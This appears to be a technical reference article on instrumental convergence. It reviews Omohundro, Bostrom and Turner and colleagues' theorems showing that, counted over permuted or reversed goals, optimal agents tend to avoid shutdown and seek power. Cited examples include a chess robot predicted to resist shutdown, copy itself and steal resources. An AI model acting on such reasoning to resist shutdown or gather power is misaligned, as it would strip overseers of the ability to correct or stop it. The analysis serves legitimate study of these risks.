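# Symmetry arguments over goal distributions, and whether avoiding shutdown or power loss is a separate convergent tendency

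## Convergent goals and three ways to negate one

Instrumental convergence is the thesis, discussed in philosophy and artificial intelligence research, that agents with very different goals will often adopt the same means, because some means are useful for almost any goal. The usual example is staying in existence, and another is acquiring resources. An agent that wants to prove theorems and an agent that wants to make paperclips will each get more of what they want if they keep running and have more energy and computing power.

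Claims about convergent goals refer to "most" goals or "a wide range" of them, but every goal one can describe has an exact reverse. If the reversed goals count too, it is not obvious that any common tendency remains. People who accept the thesis also say both that agents seek power and that they avoid shutdown or losing power, which could be two tendencies or one tendency described in two ways. Both difficulties depend on what it means to negate a goal.

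### The convergence thesis

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A utility function, u, can represent this goal by assigning higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers more. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues because it helps with a final goal. A convergent instrumental goal helps with a wide range of final goals, so agents with little else in common tend to pursue it.

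*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007; published in conference proceedings in 2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro predicted that a chess robot, his stock example, would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, all in order to play better chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduced the self-protection part to a single conditional: if the goal is to play good chess, and a robot that is off plays none, then the robot should try to stay on. This argument requires a goal that shutdown would hinder, but no survival instinct.

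In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis the form that most later authors quote. The thesis, in paraphrase, is that attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of realising its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discussed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, better technology and more resources. His case for self-preservation requires that the goal extend some way into the future and that the agent be able to do something for it if it is still around. He also noted that a program able to copy itself may care little about any particular copy, as long as something with its goal goes on acting.

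Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He observed that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people today, yet nobody has a drive to do it. *Instrumental convergence*, a reference article on the LessWrong mirror site GreaterWrong, contains a similar example. Everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, and it would be a mistake to infer that they all enjoy buying tickets. So listing "stay on" or "avoid shutdown" as a convergent goal describes what agents choose, without positing an extra motive inside them.

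Two distinctions make the thesis more exact. The first is from the philosopher David Thorstad. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates two claims in Bostrom's wording: that certain things would help to realise many goals, and that many agents would pursue those things. The second claim does not follow from the first. Thorstad's example is that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things. The formal results about "most goals" avoid this gap by assuming that each agent has one utility function and chooses the best available option by it, so the function already includes any scruples the agent has. They do not show whether real systems resemble such agents.

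The other distinction is between a strategy that helps achieve a goal and one that is the best way to achieve it. The GreaterWrong article gives the example of a $20,000 ticket to San Francisco, which gets the traveller there but is a worse purchase than a $400 ticket. Showing that a strategy beats doing nothing is therefore not enough to show that it is convergent. The article divides all strategies into a class X and everything outside X, and counts X as convergent if the best strategy for most goals is in X. It suggests a rough threshold of at least 90% of utility functions, judged intuitively. This is a claim about defaults, and exceptions are easy to construct. For example, the best way to make paperclips without superconductors will contain no superconductors.

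Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom gave a rule for counting goals to make "most" precise. A handful of varied examples was enough for their purposes, but examples can't settle what is true of most possible goals when the reverse of each goal is included.

### States, actions and rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) builds its formal theory on the Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice.

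A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and it determines either the next state or a fixed probability for each possible next state. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent receives whenever it is in that state. The reward function represents the agent's final goal. A policy specifies an action for every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more total reward.

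Total reward over an endless future can be infinite, so the model includes a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, and multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. An agent with γ near 0 gives little weight to anything beyond the next step. As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes more patient, and the rewards it gets along the way hardly matter compared with those it gets in the long run.

Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a terminal state, one from which every action leads straight back to the same state. Shutdown is distinctive in the model because an agent that enters it can reach no other state. The definition doesn't make a terminal state unpleasant. A reward function can give it any value, including the highest, in which case the agent will head for it.

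### The three-outcome example

A small example shows most of what is at issue. An agent can either accept shutdown at once or stay on and make one final choice, between a cherry and an apple. The example adapts one from Turner and Tadepalli (2022), *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, in which either a nearby ghost kills Pac-Man or he survives to reach one of two fruits.

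The agent's final goal assigns the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in one of six possible orders, which Turner and Tadepalli also list.

| Shutdown | Cherry | Apple | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | accepts shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | accepts shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | stays on, takes the cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | stays on, takes the cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | stays on, takes the apple |
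| 0 | 5 | 10 | stays on, takes the apple |

Four of the six goals lead the agent to stay on. The formal theorems generalise this kind of count to larger problems by swapping utilities between outcomes.

The table assumes a patient agent, and a less patient one could choose differently, as a calculation made for this reference (not taken from the papers) shows. Suppose the agent collects its 10, 5 or 0 at every step it spends in an end state, and nothing while it is still choosing. In the third row, shutdown is worth 5 per step and is one step away, while the cherry is worth 10 per step and is two steps away. The discounted totals are 5γ/(1 − γ) for shutdown and 10γ²/(1 − γ) for the cherry, so the cherry wins only if γ is above one half. An agent with γ = 0.4 would accept shutdown because the extra step of delay reduces the cherry's value by more than half. Turner and colleagues derive their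 conclusion about shutdown for the limit in which γ approaches 1 and the agent maximises its average reward, where only the agent's end state matters. The example makes the same assumption from here on.

In the fruit example, the agent that stays on has more power, in the sense that it can still bring about two outcomes, while the agent that accepts shutdown has only one. (Turner and colleagues have an exact measure, POWER, which averages over many goals the best value an agent can attain from a state.) More power is not automatically better here, because staying on means giving up the shutdown outcome, which is a real loss for the goals in the first two rows. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a different case, in which an agent can pick up extra resources and still do everything it could do before. The extra resources can never make its best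 plan worse, so the agent will take them unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. Similarly, if the agent in the fruit example could stay on and still switch itself off later without losing anything, staying on would never be the worse choice under any of the six goals. Because it can't, the case for staying on depends on how many goals favour each choice.

### Three things "negating" can mean

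If "seek power" is a convergent instrumental goal, a question about its negation can mean three different things. The labels (a), (b) and (c) are this report's own, and the papers cited above do not draw the distinction in this form.

Sense (a) reverses the final goal by replacing u with −u, so the best outcome becomes the worst and the worst becomes the best. The resulting agent minimizes u, which is the same as maximizing −u.

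An agent that values the cherry at 10, the apple at 5 and shutdown at 0 stays on and takes the cherry. Reversing its goal changes these values to −10, −5 and 0, so the reversed agent accepts shutdown, which now has the highest value. Here reversing the final goal also reverses the first move. But an agent that values the cherry at 10, shutdown at 5 and the apple at 0 also stays on and takes the cherry, while its reversed counterpart values the cherry at −10, shutdown at −5 and the apple at 0, so it stays on and takes the apple. These two agents rank the outcomes in opposite orders but make the same first move.

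Sense (a) compares two agents that each had their goal from the start, which is different from reversing one agent's goal partway through. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books and, through a mutation or a malicious suggestion, comes to want to burn them. The book-loving agent has a strong reason to prevent that change, since it would lead to fewer books. This is an argument for protecting one's goals, and we can't infer from it what an agent that had always wanted to burn books would do about its own survival.

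Sense (b) keeps the final goal and reverses the instrumental aim, so "seek power" becomes "avoid power". In the example, the agent would aim for shutdown, where it has no choice of fruit, instead of staying on to have that choice. The agent that ranks the cherry first, the apple second and shutdown last would then get 0 when it could have had 10. The reversed aim suits only the two goals that rank shutdown first.

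Agents that fit sense (b) are not hard to imagine in richer settings. LessWrong's *Basic AI drives*, an entry in that forum's old wiki, mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. It also mentions two AIs with the same goal, where the less capable one concludes that it should destroy itself and let the other pursue the goal alone. Self-destruction is the weaker AI's best available means to that goal, and neither AI values it for its own sake. Bostrom's wording of the convergence thesis leaves room for such exceptions. The claim that avoiding power is itself convergent is far stronger, because it means that a wide range of final goals favour avoiding power. In a choice like the one in the example, an agent cannot both seek power and avoid it.

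Sense (c) negates both the attitude and its object, so "seek to keep power" becomes "avoid losing power". In the example, "seek to stay on" becomes "avoid shutdown". The agent has two first moves, so avoiding one is the same act as making the other. In each of the six rows, an agent that satisfies one description therefore satisfies the other.

Authors differ on whether avoiding shutdown or loss is a separate tendency from gaining resources or power. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, put resistance to damage and to loss of resources under self-protection, and gave resource acquisition its own heading. Bostrom also listed self-preservation and resource acquisition separately. Turner and colleagues, by contrast, treat avoiding shutdown as one instance of seeking power. They compare two actions, and say that one seeks more power than the other if it leads, on average,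 to states with at least as much power. Staying alive seeks more power than dying in this sense, even if the agent never gains anything new. The number of distinct tendencies therefore depends on which classification is used.

### Convergent anti-goals and how to test for one

A convergent anti-goal is an outcome that agents with a wide range of final goals would act to avoid. Shutdown is the most obvious candidate, and loss of power is another.

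"Avoid" here describes what the agent does, and an agent may avoid an outcome that it doesn't consider especially bad. The agent that gives the cherry 10, shutdown 5 and the apple 0 avoids shutdown because the cherry is available and better. Without the cherry, the same agent would choose shutdown over the apple, so its avoidance depends on the other options. An agent that gives shutdown 0 and both fruits more than 0 would stay on for either fruit.

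A candidate anti-goal can meet this definition and still add nothing to the list of convergent tendencies. If agents avoid a result only because they are pursuing a goal already on the list, listing the avoidance as well counts the same tendency twice. An anti-goal is therefore separate only if the avoidance does not follow from a convergent goal already listed. The test is whether there is a case in which agents avoid the result but do not pursue the matching goal. One such case would show that the anti-goal is separate. If there is none, the anti-goal only restates the existing goal.

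No such case exists in the three-outcome example, because the first move has only two options and avoiding one means taking the other. GreaterWrong's division of strategies into X and everything outside X has the same feature whenever X is defined as the strategies that keep the agent running, since avoiding everything outside X means choosing a strategy in X. A case that passes the test would therefore need a richer setting or a less direct relation between the avoidance and the pursuit.

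The word "matching" also needs care. An agent that already has all the resources its goal requires might fight to keep them but ignore an offer of more, if accepting had some drawback for it. This agent is keeping resources without seeking to gain any, so the case separates keeping from gaining. It does not separate avoiding loss from keeping, because the pursuit that matches "avoid losing what I have" is "keep what I have". Even the separation between keeping and gaining depends on gaining having a drawback. Bostrom argued that an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources without limit if doing so had no relevant drawback, and use them to check repeatedly that there really are 32.

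### The cancellation worry

The other difficulty comes from sense (a). If the space of possible goals contains u, it also contains −u, which ranks every outcome in the reverse order. If u favours staying on, −u might therefore seem to favour shutdown just as strongly, and across all such pairs the preferences would cancel out. The tendency that Omohundro and Bostrom described would then be an artefact of the examples they chose. Chess, paperclips and theorems are all things that somebody might want more of, and nobody listed the opposite goals.

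The worry can be made precise with a short derivation, which is again this reference's own. Let p be the share of goals that favour staying on, and suppose every other goal favours shutdown. Assume that the rule for weighing goals is sign-symmetric, which means that it gives any set of goals the same weight as the set of their reversals. Assume also that reversing a goal always reverses the choice between staying on and shutdown. Then the reversals of the goals that favour staying on are exactly the goals that favour shutdown. Sign-symmetry gives these two sets the same weight, so p = 1 − p, and p is one half. There is therefore no tendency in either direction, however many fruits the agent could choose from.

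The argument is valid, so its conclusion depends on its two assumptions. The first is that a goal u and its reversal −u should get equal weight. Nothing in the definition of a utility function makes u more natural than −u, but equal weighting is still a choice, and anyone who thinks that designers or training processes produce some goals far more often than their opposites will reject it. The second is that sense (a) always brings about sense (b), so an agent whose final goals are reversed will want the opposite means. The agent that liked the cherry best and shutdown second is a counterexample, since its reversed counterpart also stays on. One counterexample is enough to refute the assumption, but it does not show whether staying on or shutting down is favored overall when all goals and their reversals are counted.

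## How swapping outcomes yields a tendency

The cancellation argument pairs each goal with its reverse. Turner and colleagues instead group goals whose utility functions use the same numbers but assign them to different outcomes. Goals in the same group need not be opposites, and we can count them to find which first move is better for more of them. The count depends on what the agent can reach after each move, so the theory begins with an exact description of the agent's options.

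### Options as visit distributions

An agent may move around forever or end up in different places by chance, so a single end state can't always describe an option. Turner and colleagues instead describe an option by the time the agent spends in each state, with later steps discounted. A policy's visit distribution lists, for each state, the sum over all steps t of γ^t times the probability that the agent is there at step t. Multiplying each entry by that state's reward and adding the results gives the policy's total value. Two policies with the same visit distribution have the same value under every goal, so they count as one option.

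Suppose that in the fruit example the agent passes through a waiting state, where it is still on and has yet to choose a fruit. It then has three options at the start, each with weight 1 on the starting state:

- Accepting shutdown puts γ/(1 − γ) on shutdown.
- Staying on for the cherry puts γ on the waiting state and γ²/(1 − γ) on the cherry.
- Staying on for the apple does the same with the apple in the cherry's place.

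The theory can leave out any option that no goal, at any discount rate, makes strictly better than all the others. Turner and colleagues call these options dominated and the rest non-dominated. For example, an agent that can settle in either of two neighbouring states can also alternate between them forever, but no reward function makes alternating the uniquely best choice.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

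A permutation reassigns a goal's utilities among the outcomes, and the goal's orbit is the set of all variants that permutations produce. A goal with three different utilities for three outcomes has six variants. A goal that gives 1 to one outcome and 0 to all others has one variant for each outcome, and a goal that gives every outcome the same utility has only one variant, itself.

The orbit of (10, 5, 0) contains the six goals already listed for the fruit example. Turner and Tadepalli show how swaps connect them. In the table below, each triple gives the utilities of shutdown, cherry and apple, in that order.

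| Goal that favours shutdown | Shutdown and cherry swapped | Shutdown and apple swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 5, 10, 0 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0, 10, 5 | 5, 0, 10 |

Each goal in the left column has two swapped versions under which the agent stays on. These four versions are all different goals, which explains the earlier count of four to two. Any three different numbers would give the same count, because shutdown gets the highest number in two of the six arrangements.

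Turner and colleagues turn this kind of count into a definition of "most". For two sets of options, A and B, they say that B is at least as good as A for most goals when, for every goal u,

(number of variants of u that strictly favour B) ≥ (number of variants of u that strictly favour A).

They compare this to a vote within each orbit, where a variant that is indifferent between A and B counts as an abstention. For example, the goal (10, 10, 0) has three variants. Two give 10 to both shutdown and one fruit, so they count as abstentions. The third gives shutdown 0, so it counts as a vote for staying on, which wins by one vote to none.

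This sense of "most" is weaker than the everyday one in that a tied vote satisfies it. Turner and colleagues therefore often add that the converse fails, which means that in at least one orbit more variants favor B than A. The definition is demanding in another way, because A must not win the vote in any orbit. It also counts all variants equally, however likely each is to be an agent's real goal, and that choice of measure is open to objection.

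The definition also applies to probability distributions over goals. Permuting a distribution changes which state gets which rewards. If a distribution draws the reward of every state independently and in the same way, permuting it changes nothing. Its orbit then has one member, and the vote reduces to the claim that B is at least as likely as A to contain the best option. A distribution concentrated on a single known goal is the opposite extreme. The theorems still apply, but they describe the goal's variants. Someone who knows that the agent's goal is (10, 5, 0) can predict that it will accept shutdown, and the four variants that stay on are irrelevant to that prediction.

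### Why a larger set wins the vote

In the fruit example, we can simply count the outcomes, and two are more than one. In general, options are lists of discounted visits, and the theorems require the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one, not just to have more members.

A set of options B contains a copy of a set A if some exchange of states turns every option in A into an option in B. The exchange must be an involution, which means it swaps states in pairs and leaves the rest alone. For example, {cherry, apple} contains a copy of {shutdown} because shutdown can be swapped with cherry.

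Turner and colleagues illustrate the idea with two pairs of states, one on the left and one on the right. An agent in the first left-hand state can stay there or alternate between the two left-hand states. An agent in the first right-hand state has the equivalent options, and it can also move to the second right-hand state and stay there. Swapping each left-hand state with its right-hand counterpart turns both left-hand options into right-hand ones and leaves one right-hand option unmatched.

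The majority follows from a short argument, simplified here and given for a single goal. Turner and colleagues prove a version that also covers distributions. Suppose B contains a copy of A, and let u be a goal under which the best option in A is strictly better than anything in B. Let u′ be the goal we get by applying the swap to u.

1. The swapped version of A's best option is in B, and its value under u′ is the same as the original's value under u. So the best of B under u′ is at least as good as the best of A under u.
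2. Swapping u′ again gives back u, so the same reasoning shows that the best of B under u is at least as good as the best of A under u′.
3. By assumption, the best of A under u is strictly better than the best of B under u. Putting the three comparisons together, the best of B under u′ is strictly better than the best of A under u′.

Every goal that favours A therefore has a partner in the same orbit that favours B. The swap is reversible, so no two goals share a partner (the mapping is injective). So at least as many goals favour B as favour A.

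Some goals that favour B may not be the partner of any goal that favours A. An agent with the goal (0, 5, 10) stays on to get the apple. Swapping the values of shutdown and cherry gives (5, 0, 10), and an agent with that goal also stays on for the apple. Goals like these can turn a tie into an outright majority for B.

The imbalance comes from the environment, not the utilities, since across an orbit every outcome receives each number equally often. If the apple is removed, the two remaining outcomes split the orbit evenly and the tendency disappears. If both fruits are reachable only through the other first move, most utility functions in the orbit favor that move instead.

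### POWER

The vote compares how many goals favour each move. POWER instead rates a single state, and Turner and colleagues define it as follows:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from state s, R(s) is the reward of s, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot affect that reward. The discount weights of all later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the remaining total into an average per step. Without this factor, the total could grow without limit as γ approached 1.

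Turner and colleagues compute POWER for rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that accepts shutdown receives the same single draw at every future step, so its POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. In the fruit example, an agent that stays on reaches the waiting state, where it can settle in the better of two states from the next step onwards. Its POWER there is the average of the larger of two draws, 2/3.

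Their left-hand pair of states is an intermediate case. The agent can remain in the first state, but it can visit the second only every other step. Its POWER in the first state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1.

The figure of 2/3 is also the share of goals for which staying on is best, four out of six. The two quantities agree because the rewards are uniform, which makes the chance that shutdown's reward is below the better fruit's equal to the better fruit's average reward. In a calculation made for this reference, where each reward is instead the square of a uniform draw, staying on is still best for two thirds of goals, but the POWER values become 1/2 for the waiting state and 1/3 for shutdown.

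POWER and the probability that an action is optimal can rank two actions in opposite orders. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3 for a fully patient agent with uniform rewards. But the first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, because the first is a detour for most goals. The claim that optimal agents tend to seek POWER is therefore not true by definition, and Turner and colleagues have to prove it for particular kinds of environment.

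POWER also depends on the distribution over goals. If the distribution contains only a goal that rewards shutdown and nothing else, shutdown has the highest POWER of any state. Turner and colleagues address this by again counting variants of the distribution. If the options at one state contain a copy of the non-dominated options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most variants of any distribution with bounded rewards, whatever the discount rate. Each comparison covers only two states. The variants for which shutdown has less POWER than the left-hand state may not be the same ones for which the left-hand state has less than the right-hand one, so the pairwise results don't establish a ranking of all three states for most variants.

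### What holds at every discount rate

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions in the same state. Call them the wide action and the narrow action. The proposition requires that the visit distributions available after the wide action contain a copy of those available after the narrow one. It then has two parts, each with a further condition:

- **POWER.** If the agent cannot return to its present state after the narrow action, the wide action leads to at least as much expected POWER for most distributions of bounded rewards.
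- **Optimality.** If the agent can reach the states on either side only by taking one of these two actions in its present state, or an action with identical effects, the wide action is at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions.

Both parts hold for every γ from 0 to 1. If the wide action also offers an option outside the copy that is uniquely best under some goal, the converse fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

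The fruit example does not meet the main requirement, because the copy has to match the narrow options step by step. The shutdown option involves two states, the start and shutdown. Each fruit option involves three, since the agent must pass through the waiting state. Swapping states cannot turn a two-state option into a three-state one.

Another calculation for this reference shows why the mismatch matters. It keeps the waiting state's reward at 0 and permutes only the utilities of the three end states. As in the earlier comparison, an agent that gives the cherry 10 and shutdown 5 accepts shutdown if γ is below one half, and the same holds with the apple in the cherry's place. The two goals that rank shutdown first also lead the agent to accept it, so an impatient agent, with γ below one half, accepts shutdown under four of the six goals, which reverses the majority.

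The tendency returns if shutdown takes an extra step. Suppose an agent that accepts shutdown must first enter a powering-down state. All three end states are now two steps away, and if the states along the way give no reward, the count is four to two for every γ above 0. The proposition also applies, because we can swap the powering-down state with the waiting state and shutdown with the cherry. The proposition covers more than the count because it permutes the rewards of all the states, including the two that the agent only passes through.

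Turner and colleagues acknowledge that environments rarely have such exact symmetries. Their main results assume a perfectly patient agent, so they don't need step-by-step matching.

### What holds for a perfectly patient agent

For an agent that maximises average reward (γ = 1), an option reduces to the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. Turner and colleagues call this a recurrent state distribution. If the agent settles in one state, that state has a share of 1, and if it alternates between two states, each has a share of a half.

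Theorem 6.13 concerns two sets of long-run options that the agent can reach from its present state. The conclusion is that, for most distributions over goals, the larger set is at least as likely as the smaller one to contain an option with the highest average reward. The theorem has two conditions:

- The larger set contains a copy of the smaller one.
- No state that appears in either set also appears in any other non-dominated long-run option.

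Without the second condition, swapping rewards between the two sets could also change the value of a third option, which might then beat both. The converse fails if the larger set includes a non-dominated option outside the copy.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to single states. It assumes the agent can reach, with certainty, at least two states in which it can settle. For most distributions over goals, the agent's other long-run options are at least as likely to include a best one as settling in any given one of these states is to be best. If the agent can also reach a third such state with certainty, the reverse comparison does not hold for most distributions.

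The fruit example has three states of this kind, so the corollary applies directly. The extra step through the waiting state makes no difference, because the agent spends none of its long-run time there. In the Pac-Man environment that Turner and colleagues use, going left means immediate death, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run options available. An agent cannot leave a terminal state, so it must never enter one if its best long-run option lies elsewhere. The corollary implies less about a state that the agent can enter and leave.

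These results describe where a patient agent ends up, but not the route it takes, so a move that gains POWER can still be a detour. To draw a conclusion about the next action, we need a fork, where two actions lead to long-run options that have nothing in common. If one action's options contain a copy of the other's, that action tends both to be optimal and to seek more POWER. In the fruit example, the choice between shutdown and staying on is a fork of this kind.

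Real agents may be very patient but not perfectly patient. POWER changes continuously with γ, so if one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also does so for all γ close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to extend their results about the probability that an action is optimal from γ = 1 to nearby values.

The argument still requires a copy when the agent is patient, and Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness can make this condition hard to meet. In an example constructed for this reference, the agent gets the fruit it aims for nine times in ten and the other fruit otherwise, but always shuts down when it chooses to. Swapping states cannot turn a certain outcome into a 90–10 mixture, so {cherry, apple} no longer contains a copy of {shutdown}.

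With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the count is still four to two in favour of staying on, because aiming for a fruit worth 10 yields at least 9 on average. Replacing the 5 with 9.5 changes the count to four to two in favour of shutdown. The two agents that give shutdown 9.5 and the fruits 10 and 0 can expect only 9 from staying on, so they accept shutdown, as do the two that give shutdown 10.

Slight unreliability has reversed the majority in this orbit, so staying on no longer wins or ties in every orbit. The tendency can still hold in a weaker form. If the three utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, staying on is best with probability 0.63, down from 0.67 when the agent always gets the fruit it wants.

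### From a majority to odds of n to 1

One copy guarantees only that at least half of each orbit weakly favours the larger set. Turner and colleagues asked whether an environment with many suitable swaps would guarantee more, and Turner and Tadepalli proved that it would.

In their definition, B contains n copies of A if there are n involutions that each turn A into a subset of B and leave the other copies unchanged. The two fruits give two copies of shutdown, one for each swap in the table.

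Their proof uses a more general property called retargetability. Think of a decision procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and returns the probability of choosing from each set of outcomes. The procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, there are n permutations that meet the following conditions:

1. Each of them turns any setting that favours A into one that favours B.
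2. The permuted settings are all among those the procedure allows.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same setting, even when they start from different ones.

The first two conditions ensure that each permutation turns the settings that favour A into permissible settings that favour B. Each permutation is reversible, so the number of settings stays the same. By the third condition, the n resulting groups do not overlap. Every orbit therefore contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. In the table, for example, applying two swaps to two goals produces four different goals.

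The odds of n to 1 count only settings with a strict preference. When indifferent settings also count, at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit weakly favours B, which is two thirds in the fruit example. Turner and Tadepalli return to the earlier paper's environment with a left-hand and a right-hand pair of states, where the agent can settle in shutdown or in any of three other states. The first theorem guaranteed that at least half of each orbit would weakly favour avoiding shutdown, and the new one raises this bound to three quarters. They suggest that in Pac-Man perhaps only one reward function in a million makes immediate death the best choice for a patient agent.

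The theorem counts only whole copies of A that fit in B. If A contains two end states and B contains three, only one copy fits, so the guaranteed odds are only 1 to 1. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the general result extends to ratios such as 3 to 2. For a single goal with five different utilities, a direct count gives 3 to 2, since the highest utility is equally likely to fall on any of the five states.

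Retargetability also covers agents that do not choose the best option. Turner and Tadepalli test several decision rules on the same six goals:

- **Boltzmann-rational agents** choose at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with utility. At the setting they use, such an agent accepts shutdown with probability about 0.993 when shutdown is worth 10, and at most 0.007 otherwise. The count is again four to two.
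- **Satisficing agents** pick at random among the outcomes that are good enough, here those worth at least 3. Two goals make the agent certain to stay on, and the other four give equal chances of staying on and shutting down. The vote is two to none, with four abstentions.

The count is also four to two for an agent that picks the outcome with the lowest utility. But a procedure that chooses shutdown whatever utilities it receives is not retargetable and has no tendency to stay on.

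In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner claimed that the vast majority of objective functions give higher scores to plans that avoid shutdown. The original theorem supports only the weaker claim that at least half do. The later theorem supports a vast majority, but only where the outcomes that require staying on contain many copies of the shutdown outcome.

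The result never covers all goals. If there are n other end states and every utility is different, shutdown has the highest utility in exactly one of every n + 1 arrangements. So even with a million alternatives to shutdown, every such orbit contains goals for which a patient agent does best by accepting shutdown.

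## Why reversing every goal leaves shutdown avoidance in place

To find out which first move is most common when we count every goal along with its reverse, we need to know how agents with reversed goals choose and how often they make the same first move as their counterparts with the original goals.

### Agents that minimize

In an appendix, Turner and Tadepalli work through the six goals of the fruit example for "anti-optimal" agents, which minimize u (or equivalently, maximize −u). The table below shows these agents' choices alongside those of agents that maximize u.

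| Shutdown | Cherry | Apple | Agent that maximizes u | Agent that minimizes u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | accepts shutdown | stays on, takes the apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | accepts shutdown | stays on, takes the cherry |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | stays on, takes the cherry | stays on, takes the apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | stays on, takes the cherry | accepts shutdown |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | stays on, takes the apple | stays on, takes the cherry |
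| 0 | 5 | 10 | stays on, takes the apple | accepts shutdown |

The minimizers accept shutdown in the two rows where it has the lowest number and stay on in the other four, the same split as for the maximizers. Reversing all six goals changes which of them lead to shutdown, but not how many do.

The count survives because, across an orbit, shutdown gets the lowest number exactly as often as it gets the highest.

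Turner and Tadepalli generalise this in the third part of their Proposition A.11. Let C be the set of all the agent's options, and let A and B be subsets of C. Suppose B contains n copies of A, and each of the n swaps leaves C unchanged as a set. Then every orbit contains at least n times as many variants whose lowest-valued options include some in B and none in A as variants whose lowest-valued options include some in A and none in B.

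The result for maximizers holds for every utility function, including −u, so reversing the goals requires no new proof. The orbit of −u consists of the reversals of all the goals in u's orbit, so counting its maximizers is the same as counting the minimizers in the orbit of u. Turner and Tadepalli apply this to Pac-Man and conclude that agents that minimize average reward tend to stay alive at first, just as agents that maximize it do.

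Their Theorem A.13 goes further and covers any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. The argument has two steps:

1. If we apply the same swap to the options and to the utility function, every expected utility stays the same. The agent is therefore as likely to choose from the copy of A under the swapped goal as it was to choose from A under the original one.
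2. The copy lies inside B, so the agent is at least as likely to choose something from B as something from the copy.

The theorem covers the Boltzmann-rational and satisficing agents described earlier, as well as agents with stranger decision rules. In an example made for this report, an agent picks the outcome whose utility is closest to 3. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, it always picks the outcome worth 5, so it accepts shutdown in two of the six rows and stays on in four. The tendency therefore depends on the agent responding to the utilities and ignoring which outcomes they belong to, whether or not it prefers high ones.

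### Pairing each goal with its reverse

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow proves the premise behind the worry about reversed goals. If two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires make the first act more rational and infinitely many make the second more rational. He adds that this doesn't count against the convergence thesis, which is about what agents are likely to do. Two infinite sets of goals can have very different probabilities. If the three utilities in the fruit example are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, infinitely many goals rank shutdown first, but their total probability is only one third.

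We can check whether the weights balance by comparing each goal with its reverse. Each row of the table makes this comparison, because minimizing u is the same as maximizing −u. Both agents stay on in two rows, and in the other four, one stays on while the other accepts shutdown. No row has both agents accepting shutdown.

With these particular numbers, we can even find the pairs inside the original six goals. Reversing (10, 5, 0) gives (−10, −5, 0). Adding 10 to every outcome does not affect a patient agent's choice, and it turns the reversed goal into (0, 5, 10), which is another row of the table. The six goals then form three pairs, again written in the order shutdown, cherry, apple:

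- (10, 5, 0) and (0, 5, 10) make opposite first moves.
- (10, 0, 5) and (0, 10, 5) make opposite first moves.
- (5, 10, 0) and (5, 0, 10) both stay on.

The first two pairs cancel, together adding two agents that avoid shutdown and two that choose it. The goals in the third pair rank the fruits in opposite order, but neither ranks shutdown first, so both agents avoid it and the total becomes four to two in favor of avoiding shutdown.

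No pair of goals u and −u can do the same for shutdown, whatever u is. Accepting shutdown is a single option. If it is strictly best under u, every other option is worth less. Reversing the signs makes every other option worth more, so shutdown is strictly worst under −u, and an agent that maximizes −u will choose some other option. (This derivation is this reference's own, as are the calculations in the rest of this section unless otherwise credited.)

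Under any sign-symmetric measure, let a be the share of goals for which shutdown is strictly best. Reversing these goals gives exactly the goals for which shutdown is strictly worst, so those also have share a. If the agent has any alternative to shutdown, no goal can belong to both groups, so 2a ≤ 1 and shutdown is strictly best for at most half of all goals.

We can also say where the surplus comes from. Let m be the share of goals for which shutdown is neither strictly best nor strictly worst. The three groups make up all goals, so

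2a + m = 1, and a = (1 − m)/2.

If no goal has a tie for first place, staying on is best for every goal that doesn't rank shutdown first, which is a share of (1 + m)/2. In the fruit example, m is one third, so staying on is best for two thirds of goals. The majority comes entirely from goals that rank shutdown somewhere in the middle, because their reversals also avoid shutdown. The original argument effectively relied on m being zero.

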